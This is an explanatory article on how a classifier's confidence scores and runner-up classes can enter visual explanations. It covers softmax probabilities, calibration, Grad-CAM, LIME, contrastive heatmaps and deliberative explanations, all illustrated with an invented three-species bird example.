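# Using a classifier's confidence and its runner-up classes to explain why it made a prediction

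## What a classifier's output says, and what a single heatmap leaves out

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of arithmetic using numbers learned from labelled pictures. The network gives every class a score, but most applications keep only the class with the highest score. Nobody can tell why a network chose a class by reading its millions of learned numbers, so researchers have built explanation methods. For pictures, these methods usually produce a heatmap, which is the same picture with colour over the places that contributed most to the highest-scoring class.

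Such a heatmap normally omits how sure the prediction is and which other classes came close, though the network has already computed both. One line of work in computer vision tries to add this information, so that the explanation of a doubtful prediction names the competing classes and shows which parts of the picture favour each.

### Logits, probabilities and four readings of doubt

The raw score for a class is its *logit*. It can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits into shares that add up to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

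$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its softmax probability. Softmax ranks the classes in the same order as their logits. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In an invented example, a classifier assigns a bird photograph logits of 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5 for species A, B and C. The exponentials of these logits are 20.09, 12.18 and 1.65, which sum to 33.92, so the probabilities are 0.592, 0.359 and 0.049. The classifier answers A, and a user who sees only that label won't know that B, the *runner-up class*, has a probability of more than a third.

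There are several ways to boil the list of probabilities down to one number for doubt.

| Reading | Formula | A/B/C photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | $p_{(1)}$ | 0.592 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.233 |
| Normalised entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k \,/\, \log K$ | 0.75 |
| Difficulty score | $1 - s$ | 0.408 |

The subscripts in brackets give the rank, $K$ is the number of classes, and $s$ is a *confidence score*, a number from 0 to 1 for how sure the classifier is. The largest probability often serves as that score, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calls it the canonical baseline for predicting when an image classifier will fail. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) divides it by $\log K$ so that it ranges from 0 (all the probability on one class) to 1 (all classes equally probable).

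The difficulty score depends on the confidence score used to compute it. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023) try three confidence scores in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*. The largest probability and one minus the normalised entropy are both self-referential, meaning they come from the classifier's own output. The third is an *easiness score*, for which a separate network learns to predict which pictures will be hard for the classifier. For the photograph above, the largest probability gives a difficulty of 0.41 and the entropy-based score gives 0.75. Both figures are correct, but they are on different scales, so a reader learns little from a difficulty score reported without its formula.

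These measures can rank the same images in opposite orders. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The first prediction is surer by largest probability, but the second is surer by margin, at 0.32 against 0.21. Normalised entropy agrees with the largest probability here, since it is lower for the first image (0.66) than for the second (0.91). It can disagree with the margin because it uses the probabilities of all the classes, while the margin uses only the top two.

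*Know When to Abstain* (2025), which covers classifiers that may decline to answer, gives conditions that determine whether the largest probability or the gap between the top two logits is the better guide to error. If the largest probability equals the true chance that the prediction is right, it is an optimal score, meaning that no other score lets fewer errors through for the same share of correct predictions kept. The logit gap is also optimal if, in addition, the classes from third place down hold far less probability than the runner-up. The A/B/C photograph comes fairly close to meeting this second condition. Without C, the logit gap of 0.5 alone would set A's probability at 0.622, not far from the actual 0.592. The image with 0.22 on its third class is far from meeting it. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations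 found that more elaborate scores rarely catch wrong predictions better than simple ones.

All of these numbers describe the whole image, though. A margin of 0.233 doesn't show which class came second or which part of the bird supports that class.

### Whether 0.592 means 59 in 100

Most people would take a confidence of 0.592 to mean that the classifier is right about 59 times in 100 such cases. Agreement of this kind between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct predictions is *calibration*. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, for every value $p$,

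$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. They found that networks of their day fell well short. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer network was substantially higher than its accuracy.

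Some newer image models are underconfident, so the common claim that neural networks are overconfident no longer holds in general. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three such models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, and found all of them underconfident on ordinary test pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2 per cent against 81.8 per cent) but less well calibrated. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number, removed most of ConvNeXt's calibration error.

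The definition covers only the predicted class, which is a problem for explanations that also name competitors. A classifier could satisfy it perfectly and still put the wrong species in second place, or give the right runner-up far too much or too little probability. So even if the 0.592 for A is well calibrated, the 0.359 for B may not be.

### From the whole picture to its parts

An *attribution map* gives each location in the picture a number for its contribution to a chosen output, and a heatmap is that map in colour. The simplest recipe multiplies gradient by activation. Partway through the network the picture has become a coarse grid, and each cell $(i,j)$ of the grid holds a list of numbers $F_{ij}$, the activations, which respond to visual patterns at that place. The gradient of an output $g$ gives the rate at which the output would change if each activation rose slightly. Multiply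 each activation by its gradient, add up within the cell, and the result is the cell's attribution:

$$a_{ij} = \left[\nabla g(F)\right]_{ij}^{\top} F_{ij}$$

Suppose the invented bird consists of three patches and each logit is the sum of the patches' contributions. Gradient times activation, applied to a logit, then recovers each patch's contribution to that logit exactly.

| Patch | A | B | C |
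|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Body | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The heatmap for the prediction is column A, with a bright head, a dimmer body and a dark tail. Every entry is correct, but the map explains poorly why the classifier chose A over B. It highlights the body, which adds exactly as much to B as to A and so is no reason to prefer either. The tail is dark even though it supplies two fifths of B's logit and therefore does much to keep A's probability down at 0.592.

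The layers after the grid usually do more than add, so the map is only an approximation that holds near the given picture. The map also depends on which output's gradient is taken. Wang and Vasconcelos use the probability, whereas *Grad-CAM*, the best-known method of the family, uses the logit.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell, Das and colleagues, 2016) starts from the last convolutional layer, the last one that retains information about position. The activations there form a stack of grids, called channels. For a chosen class, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get that channel's weight, adds the weighted channels together, and sets every negative value to zero. This produces a coarse map, which software then enlarges to the size of the picture. *Grad-CAM* justifies the zeroing on the grounds that negative locations probably belong to other classes. The map shows the chosen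 class more cleanly because this step discards evidence about competing classes.

The Grad-CAM paper describes the method as class-discriminative and demonstrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat, and the map for "boxer" covers only the dog. Because the two animals are in different places, the demonstration doesn't show what happens when two classes are plausible labels for the same animal.

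### A guitar, a Labrador and a flute

Popular explanation methods have been used to explain several classes at once since they were introduced. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, records how the probability of one class changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation for that class. The paper applied LIME to Google's Inception network, using a photograph whose top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and showed ten patches for each.

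The patches looked sensible, and those for "electric guitar" helped show how an acoustic guitar could be mislabelled. The 2016 demonstration showed competing classes with their regions, but it didn't link the classes to each other. LIME explains each class separately, with a new weighted sum, so viewers have to work out for themselves which patches favour the electric guitar over the acoustic one. The margin of 0.08 and the Labrador close behind appear only in the list of probabilities, and nothing connects that list to the patches.

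In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) used a second class to argue against heatmaps altogether. She showed two maps for one photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A map that would serve equally well for an absurd answer does little to explain the right one. Rudin's sharper criticism is that papers tend to show only the map for the correct class, so readers never get the chance to notice the similarity. The underlying limitation, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), is that such maps highlight the pixels that go into a prediction but do not explain how the network uses them.

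The husky is a single example, and a systematic count took some years to appear. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, sampled 1,000 test pictures for each network and kept those the network classified correctly. They made one map for the top class and one for the runner-up, then compared the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each. A method passed this lenient test if the typical overlap was significantly below one half. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM passed on one of four networks, and it failed on that one too when they read the activations from a different layer. They were testing rivals to their own method, which passed in every case. A failed test also doesn't prove that two maps are the same, but the similar maps for the husky and the flute were evidently not an isolated case.

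Overlapping maps can be accurate. In the A/B/C photograph, the body supports both A and B, so an accurate map for either class has to show it. We can't tell just by looking at two similar maps whether the similarity is a fault of the method or correctly reflects evidence that the classes share.

### Why birds make it worse

Classes usually share evidence in *fine-grained classification*, where they are species of bird or models of car and differ in small details. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this leads to similar heatmaps. When Grad-CAM works on the last layer before a linear classifier, its weight for each channel is, up to a constant, the classifier's own weight for that channel and class. Two species with similar weights therefore get similar maps on any image. For example, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are both blue and differ mainly in the colour of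 the wings. On a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, the maps for the two species are nearly identical and centre on the blue body. The Blue Grosbeak map is correct, because the body does raise that species' score, but the body also raises the score for Grandala.

Wang and Vasconcelos report the same on CUB, a standard set of photographs that mostly show a single bird. Grad-CAM maps cover most of the bird and hardly vary among the most probable species. For a picture that the network labels "Cardinal" with confidence 0.76, such a map would help explain why the network chose a bird over a dog, but not why it chose Cardinal over Summer Tanager. Their remedies include *deliberative explanations*, which list image regions where the network is uncertain between two classes and name the two classes for each region.

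Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, treat the two kinds of map as answers to different questions, "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". They also point out that most existing tests measure only how well a map answers the first, by tracking a single class's score as pixels are removed. A map that answers the second question well might score no better on such a test, or even worse. In the A/B/C case, covering the body lowers A's logit by 1, so a map that doesn't highlight the body would get no credit for that drop.

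### Accurate by what standard

An explanation can be "accurate" in two senses. *Faithfulness* is how well it reflects what the model actually used, and *plausibility* is how well it matches what people consider relevant. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. They wrote about language software, but the warning applies equally to images. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Labels made by people do not help either, since they record what the model *should* have used. If a classifier recognised a seabird by the water behind it, for example, a heatmap that highlighted the beak would look right to an ornithologist but mislead her about what the model used.

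If users make better decisions when they see explanations, that does not prove the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight words and would make better decisions, even though none of the explanations would reflect how the model reached its answers.

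Researchers often measure a heatmap's plausibility by comparing it with parts that people have marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes of highlighted text. Removing the bright regions and watching the output comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it is only a proxy because the decision process cannot be observed directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that the available proxies rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of that process. Removal tests, for instance, assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg record without endorsing. The three patches of the invented bird satisfy it because the example was built that way, but the parts of an input to a real network may not.

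The claim that confidence scores and runner-up classes improve a visual explanation can't be tested until it specifies what "improve" means. It could mean that the heatmap more closely matches the parts of the image people would point to, better predicts how removing a region changes the probabilities, or helps someone tell a Cardinal from a Summer Tanager.

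## Mathematical analysis: how competing classes enter a heatmap through the softmax

A heatmap for species A can explain either A's logit or A's probability. A higher logit for A guarantees a higher probability only if the other logits stay fixed, which they rarely do. Covering one patch of the bird changes every species' logit, and A's probability depends on all of them. A few lines of calculus show exactly how the competing classes enter the heatmap.

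### The gradient of a softmax probability

Differentiating the softmax formula shows how A's probability responds to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial z_a} = p_a(1-p_a), \qquad \frac{\partial p_a}{\partial z_c} = -\,p_a\,p_c \quad (c \neq a)$$

Raising A's own logit raises $p_a$. Raising a competitor's logit lowers it, and lowers it more if that competitor is already probable. The logits in turn depend on the activations, so the chain rule gives

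$$\nabla p_a = p_a(1-p_a)\,\nabla z_a - \sum_{c \neq a} p_a\,p_c\,\nabla z_c$$

The probabilities sum to one, so $1-p_a$ equals the sum of the competitors' probabilities. Substituting that sum lets the terms pair off:

$$\nabla p_a = p_a \sum_{c \neq a} p_c\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_c)$$

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same result in slightly different notation. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, carries it from gradients to Grad-CAM heatmaps. (One line of the printed proof has a sign reversed, but the final formula is right.)

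A *contrastive map* is an attribution map for the difference between one class and one or more others. By the formula above, a map of A's probability is already contrastive, because it subtracts each competitor's logit map, weighted in proportion to that competitor's probability. A map of A's logit has no such terms. Both kinds of map for the invented bird are shown below.

| Patch | Logit map, A | Probability map, A | Probability map, B | Probability map, C |
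|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 0.377 | −0.310 | −0.066 |
| Body | 1 | 0.014 | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Tail | 0 | −0.213 | 0.230 | −0.017 |

On the head, A leads B by 1.5 and C by 2, so the entry is 0.592 × (0.359 × 1.5 + 0.049 × 2), or 0.377. On the body, A and B are equal, so only A's small lead over C contributes, and C has little weight. The body is therefore close to zero in the probability map, although it is half as bright as the head in the logit map. The tail is dark in the logit map but negative in the probability map because it favours B. Each row sums to zero across the three probability maps, apart from rounding, because any probability one species gains must come from the others.

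The entries of a probability map are rates of change, so they only approximate the effect of deleting a patch. Deleting the head from the sums lowers A's probability by 0.361 (the map has 0.377), deleting the body lowers it by 0.018 (the map has 0.014), and deleting the tail raises it by 0.174 (the map has 0.213). The approximation gets the signs and the order right here, but it isn't guaranteed to in a deep network.

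For the identity to hold for a finished heatmap, every later step must also be linear. Grad-CAM's averaging over each channel is linear, so Cai's version of the formula holds until the last step, where Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. The formula does not hold for methods that clip the gradients earlier, such as LayerCAM.

### Two live classes give mirror images

Suppose only A and B have any appreciable probability. Then $p_a + p_b = 1$, and the sum shrinks to a single term:

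$$\nabla p_a = p_a\,p_b\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_b) = -\nabla p_b$$

Without class C, the bird's probability map for A is 0.353 on the head, 0 on the body and −0.235 on the tail. The map for B has the same values with opposite signs. With only two classes, a heatmap for the runner-up therefore adds no information if the first heatmap shows both positive and negative values.

Showing B's map alongside A's adds information if the software has removed the negative values. A's map then shows only the head and B's map shows only the tail, so a viewer needs both to see what either map would have shown with its negative values included.

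A third class breaks the symmetry. In the table above, the body is slightly positive for both A and B because it is evidence for each of them over C. How far two real maps are from being mirror images therefore depends on the probability outside the top two classes.

### The elephant and the not-zebra

Early work mostly used logits, the class scores before the softmax. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman ranked pixels by how strongly a class's logit responds to a small change in each pixel, as Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) recount in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*. Zintgraf and her co-authors tried both the logits and the softmax outputs and showed the results side by side.

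They slide a small window over the picture, replace its contents with 20 samples of plausible pixels drawn from a statistical model of the surroundings, and record the average change in the output, so the method doesn't need gradients. They record the plain change for a score before the softmax, and the change in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, for a probability. For one photograph of an elephant, the three classes that the network AlexNet ranked highest were all kinds of elephant. The maps for these classes look alike before the softmax, since similar features identify every kind. After the softmax the maps differ, and they show that the network used the ears to decide between the three.

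This comparison rests on a few photographs judged by eye. A class's probability can also drop either because the evidence for it has weakened or because the evidence for another class has grown. A logit map doesn't have this ambiguity, which is an advantage for someone who only wants to know what raised one particular score.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found the same similarity between maps with *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This method passes a class's logit back through the network. Each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. On three networks, the maps for the top three classes were almost identical, and so was a map for ten classes picked at random from the top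 hundred. They argue that a given picture activates the same neurons whichever class is being explained, and that relevance can flow back only through active neurons, so changing the class changes the amounts of relevance but not the pattern.

Their remedy is to make a second map for the opposite of the class (for a zebra, the "not-zebra"), subtract it and set what is negative to zero:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

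They construct the opposite in two ways. One rule takes the zebra's score, divides it equally among all the other classes and propagates it back from there. The other flips the sign of the weights that lead into the zebra's output. Relevance then goes to evidence that had counted against the zebra, but this rule uses no other class, so the result carries no information about any particular competitor.

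Equal division ignores how probable each competing class is. In the bird example, it splits A's score of 3 into 1.5 for B and 1.5 for C, though B is seven times as probable as C. The body is the only evidence for C, so all of C's 1.5 is assigned to the body. After the subtraction, the head has 1.7, the body −1.1 and the tail −0.6. Setting the negatives to zero leaves only the head, which is a fair picture of why A won. But the discarded values are misleading, because they make the body look worse for A than the tail, when the body is neutral between A and B and the tail is the main evidence for B.

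### Mean, max and weighted contrasts

The difficulty is deciding how much of each competing class to subtract. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) compares three sets of weights. Here $M_a$ denotes the logit map of class $a$, and $K$ is the number of classes.

$$\text{mean: } M_a - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq a} M_c \qquad\quad \text{max: } M_a - M_{b}$$

$$\text{weighted: } M_a - \sum_{c \neq a} \alpha_c M_c, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k \neq a} e^{z_k}} = \frac{p_c}{1-p_a}$$

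In the max contrast, $b$ is the class other than $a$ with the highest logit. The weights $\alpha_c$ are the competitors' softmax probabilities when $a$ is left out of the softmax. For A in the bird example, B gets a weight of 0.88 and C gets 0.12.

| Patch | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.56 |
| Body | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Tail | −0.5 | −1 | −0.88 |

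The mean contrast is tolerable with three classes, but with the 200 species of CUB each competitor gets a weight of 1/199, so the runner-up has almost no effect. Wang and Wang found the mean-contrast version of Grad-CAM almost the same as the original. The max contrast compares each class only with its strongest competitor, so it always gives exact mirror images for the top two classes, however close the third class is. In one of their photographs, the bird's head supported both the most probable species, Groove-billed Ani, and the third, Shiny Cowbird. The weighted map showed that the head supported the cowbird more strongly. The max contrast didn't show this because it never compares those two species when explaining the ani.

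The weighted contrast turns out to be the probability map again. Wang and Wang call the two equivalent. More precisely, they differ by a factor that is the same everywhere in the picture:

$$\nabla p_a = p_a(1-p_a)\Big(\nabla z_a - \sum_{c \neq a}\alpha_c \nabla z_c\Big)$$

Multiplying the head's 1.56 by 0.592 × 0.408 gives back 0.377. One backward pass from the probability gives the same result as computing 200 maps and combining them. The weights come from the classifier's own probabilities, so dividing the logits by a temperature would change the competitors' relative weights.

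The expression in brackets is also the gradient of the log-odds of A, since $\log \frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = z_a - \log\sum_{c \neq a} e^{z_c}$. Zintgraf and her co-authors tracked these log-odds as they replaced patches of the elephant. Their maps after the softmax therefore show how the log-odds respond to large changes to the picture, and the weighted contrast shows how they respond to vanishingly small ones.

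Wang and Wang cite an earlier attempt to use the softmax in this way. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) started relevance propagation from the softmax gradient instead of from equal shares. In the bird example, the starting values would be 0.242 for A, −0.213 for B and −0.029 for C. Wang and Wang consider this starting point insufficiently justified, and the example supports their objection. Propagation in proportion to each patch's contribution distributes exactly the amount it starts with, regardless of the logit's size. The body therefore receives −0.033, and the evidence that A and B share no longer cancels.

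Wang and Wang also argue for contrast using classifiers with only two classes. Such a classifier can have a single output, whose sigmoid gives the probability of "yes", or two outputs and a softmax. A feature's effect is given by one weight in the single-output version and by the difference between two weights in the two-output version. Wang and Wang prove that the two versions behave alike in training. Explaining one logit of the two-output version would therefore give a different account of an equivalent classifier.

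How much of this was new is open to dispute. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, point out that people had long computed gradients from the probability, and that even the Grad-CAM paper mentions doing so. They see the contribution as the proof of what such a map contains. The proof has practical value because software often hides the choice between logits and probabilities. Classifiers in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually end at the logits, and Wang and Wang note that popular explanation tools therefore apply methods designed for probabilities to logits.

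### Adding the same evidence to every class

Adding ten to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the added amount need not be a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, let it be any function $g$ of the picture:

$$\tilde{z}_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } k$$

The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one on every picture, but its logit gradients all change by $\nabla g$, and $g$ is arbitrary. If $g$ adds 5 to the tail of the bird for every species, A's logit map becomes 2, 1 and 5. The brightest patch is now the tail, which is the strongest evidence against A. Any contrast whose weights on the competitors sum to one cancels $g$, so the mean, max and weighted contrasts do not change, and neither does the probability map.

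*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters a working image classifier by adding the same term to every logit. The term depends on the units at one corner of the last pooling layer. This strongly distorts a Grad-CAM map for locating a soccer ball when the map is computed from the logits, but has no effect when it is computed from the probabilities.

That required deliberate tampering, but Lerma and Lucas argue that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit maps. They give no observed case. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look so sensible if logit gradients can be anything. They hypothesise that a class's logit also behaves like a rough, unnormalised measure of how likely a picture is among pictures of that class. If so, the logit's gradient points towards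 a more typical member of the class.

To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with an extra term that moved the implied likelihoods closer to the real distribution of pictures or further from it. They then generated pictures from each network by starting with random noise and following the logit gradient upward. An independently trained classifier recognised the intended class in 59 per cent of pictures from the ordinary network, 73 per cent from the network with better likelihoods and 16 per cent from the one with worse. The gradient maps were also cleaner with better likelihoods and noisier with worse. Both altered networks were less accurate classifiers than the original (72.2 and 74.9 per cent against 78.0), so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Training with a plain penalty on the size of the gradients raised the recognition rate to 80 per cent, a result that surprised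 them and that they didn't explain.

If they are right, a logit map shows what is typical of a class more than what separates it from the next one. That would fit the blue body in the maps for Blue Grosbeak and Grandala. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers at all, but they also see a problem with the alternative. The training loss for one picture is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to this loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. So although networks with exactly the same predictions have the same probability maps, networks with almost the same predictions may not.

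### When one class has nearly all the probability

The factor $p_a(1-p_a)$ peaks at 0.25 and falls towards zero as the classifier becomes certain, which makes the probability map fainter. If something elsewhere in the photograph added 5 to A's logit, A's probability would rise to 0.995 and the head's entry in the probability map would fall from 0.377 to 0.007. Software normally rescales a heatmap so that its brightest point gets full colour. This makes a faint map visible, but it also magnifies rounding errors and noise. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that the network labels correctly with a probability within $10^{-15}$ of one. Grad-CAM locates the animal when it is computed from the logit but not when it is computed from the probability.

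The logarithm of the probability looks like a remedy, but its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_a = \sum_{c \neq a} p_c\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_c)$$

Using the log-probability removes the leading factor $p_a$ but keeps the competitors' probabilities, which still go to zero as $p_a$ approaches one. The logarithm therefore helps only with improbable classes. For instance, the head's entry in C's map grows in magnitude from −0.066 to −1.364. For any one class and picture, the log-probability map is the probability map divided by $p_a$, so the two should look the same after rescaling. Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between them with Grad-CAM, but did see one with a variant that sums gradients over a series of pictures, where $p_a$ varies.

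Cai's solution is to explain the sum of the logit and the log-probability. As $p_a$ nears one, the log-probability's contribution fades, leaving the logit map, and the axolotl reappears. Cai presents this as combining the advantages of both scores, but it also brings back a drawback of the logit. For the bird, the combined map is 2.64, 1.02 and −0.36, so the shared body is prominent again. Any function added to all the logits also affects the map again.

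The log-odds avoid both problems because their gradient has no vanishing factor and shared evidence cancels. When A's logit gains 5 from elsewhere, the weighted contrast on the three patches stays at exactly 1.56, 0.06 and −0.88, because the weights depend only on how B compares with C. Computing the contrast directly from the logits is best, since dividing a near-zero probability gradient by a near-zero factor would bring back the rounding errors.

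Even a stable contrast may add little when the runner-up's probability is close to zero. Eriksson and colleagues saw no visible difference between contrastive and ordinary maps in such cases. The second class is often much closer to the third than to the first. The weights then spread over many classes, whose maps largely cancel when combined, leaving a map close to the winner's logit map.

Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities. Networks learn by reducing a loss that depends on the probability of the correct class, so the gradient of that probability captures an activation's full effect on the loss, while the gradient of a single logit captures only part of it. They make an exception for Grad-CAM, where the vanishing gradient may make logits the better choice, but recommend probabilities for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image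 to the real one. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the reverse, with Grad-CAM-family methods doing better with probabilities and path methods doing better with logits.

### Why a correct formula can still give a useless map

The softmax identity holds for any classifier that ends in a softmax, even if its heatmaps make no sense. When Eriksson and colleagues applied contrastive Grad-CAM to a Vision Transformer, most of the maps seemed unrelated to the image. A transformer mixes information from distant parts of the image at every layer, so a cell in its late grids needn't correspond to the same place in the image. The subtraction was still valid, but the values subtracted no longer had a clear location. A different method, which traces the network's attention back through the layers, gave sensible maps on the same architecture.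 For a dish that could have been pad thai or rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other.

Tests that score maps by their effect on the probability provide less evidence than they seem to. Wang and Wang found that weighted maps changed the probabilities more than logit maps did, and the replication produced the same result. Eriksson and colleagues call this very much expected, since a map built from the gradient of the probability should score higher when the test measures the probability. By the same logic, a logit map should score higher when the test measures the logit. In both teams' experiments, changing pixels according to the logit gradient did raise the logit, but without a matching rise in accuracy. Wang and Wang say the choice of map depends on the purpose. In their experiments, logit maps were better for locating the object and probability maps for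 showing the contrast between classes.

Another shortcoming of a probability map is that it adds all the competitors together, so it does not show which one a region supports. The bird's tail has a value of −0.213 entirely because of B, but A's map does not identify B as the cause. Contrasts can also cancel. If B and C are equally probable, a patch that favours A over B by 1 and C over A by 1 gets a value of zero, the same as a patch of empty sky. The formula has a separate term $p_a\,p_c\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_c)$ for each competitor $c$, and a map can show both contrasts only if it keeps these terms separate.

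## Locating the regions that competing classes share, and those that separate them

A heatmap can keep competing classes separate by taking them two at a time. *Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) explains a doubtful prediction with a list of *insecurities*, each consisting of an image region and a pair of classes that the region supports. A year later, Wang and Vasconcelos added the *discriminant map*, which marks regions that support one class but not another. Both methods multiply attribution maps together, including one for the classifier's confidence or its complement, the difficulty score. How much this map contributes depends on where the score comes from.

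### From five classes to a ranked list of regions

Wang and Vasconcelos combined the two methods in 2023 in a framework they call GALORE. Its version of a *deliberative explanation* takes six steps:

1. Take the five classes with the highest probabilities.
2. List every pair of these classes, which gives ten pairs.
3. Compute an attribution map for each class's probability and one for the difficulty score, then rescale every map to run from 0 to 1.
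4. For each pair, multiply its two class maps and the difficulty map, location by location.
5. Keep the locations where the product exceeds a threshold. They form the region, and the region with its pair of classes is one insecurity.
6. Rank the insecurities by the average value of the product inside the region.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$I_{ab} = N(p_a)\cdot N(p_b)\cdot N(1-s)$$

where $N(\cdot)$ is the rescaled attribution map of an output and $s$ is the confidence score. The product is large only at locations that contribute strongly to both classes and to the difficulty. The method is cheap, because six maps are enough for all ten products.

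The main example is a photograph that the network labels "Pelagic Cormorant". The other candidates are Brandt Cormorant, Fish Crow, Common Raven and White-necked Raven. The first insecurity covers the head and pairs Brandt Cormorant with Common Raven. The fourth comes from the black legs and fan-shaped black tail, which Common Ravens share with White-necked Ravens. Pelagic Cormorant appears in only three of the six insecurities.

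A pair that leaves out the predicted class can still cast doubt on the prediction, because it shows that part of the bird looks like two other species. It doesn't show whether that part also supports Pelagic Cormorant. The pairs that include Pelagic Cormorant are the better starting point for finding out what the network might have confused with it.

From the five most probable classes, the 2019 version picks the three with the largest attribution at each location and pairs them with one another. It makes a map for every pair formed at one or more locations. This leaves out two species that are never both in the top three at the same location, for instance because only the head supports one and only the tail supports the other. GALORE makes a map for every pair, including pairs with no evidence in common.

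The ranking therefore matters more in GALORE, especially if the threshold keeps a fixed share of the picture, because every pair then gets a region. Strengths are comparable only between regions of the same size, because raising the threshold leaves only the brightest locations, which raises the average for any pair.

### The shared body of the invented bird

Rescaling a map subtracts its lowest value, then divides the result by its new highest value. Rescaling the probability maps of the A/B/C photograph gives the first three columns below. The other columns are the products of pairs of these maps, leaving out the difficulty map for now.

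| Patch | A | B | C | A × B | A × C | B × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body | 0.385 | 0.590 | 0.884 | 0.227 | 0.341 | 0.522 |
| Tail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For A and B, the product correctly picks out the body, which adds 1 to each species' logit.

The result for B and C is wrong because the tail gets the highest possible value even though it adds nothing to C's logit. Every entry in C's probability map is negative, and the tail is the least negative, so rescaling makes it C's brightest patch. Rescaling also hides that C's probability is only 0.049. A ranking by strength would put B against C on the tail first, ahead of the real competition between A and B.

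Empty background causes a similar problem. Suppose the photograph has a fourth patch, of sky, that adds nothing to any logit. Its value is zero in all three probability maps, but rescaling raises it to 0.361 for A and 0.574 for B. The product for A and B is then 0.207 on the sky, barely below the body's 0.227. In C's map, the sky is the brightest patch.

Setting negative values to zero before rescaling would fix both errors. The sky would be zero, C would be excluded because it has no positive entries, and only the body would remain for A and B. *Deliberative Explanations* mentions using positive contributions, which may mean this step. In GALORE, the Grad-CAM formula includes this step, but the formula for gradient times activation does not.

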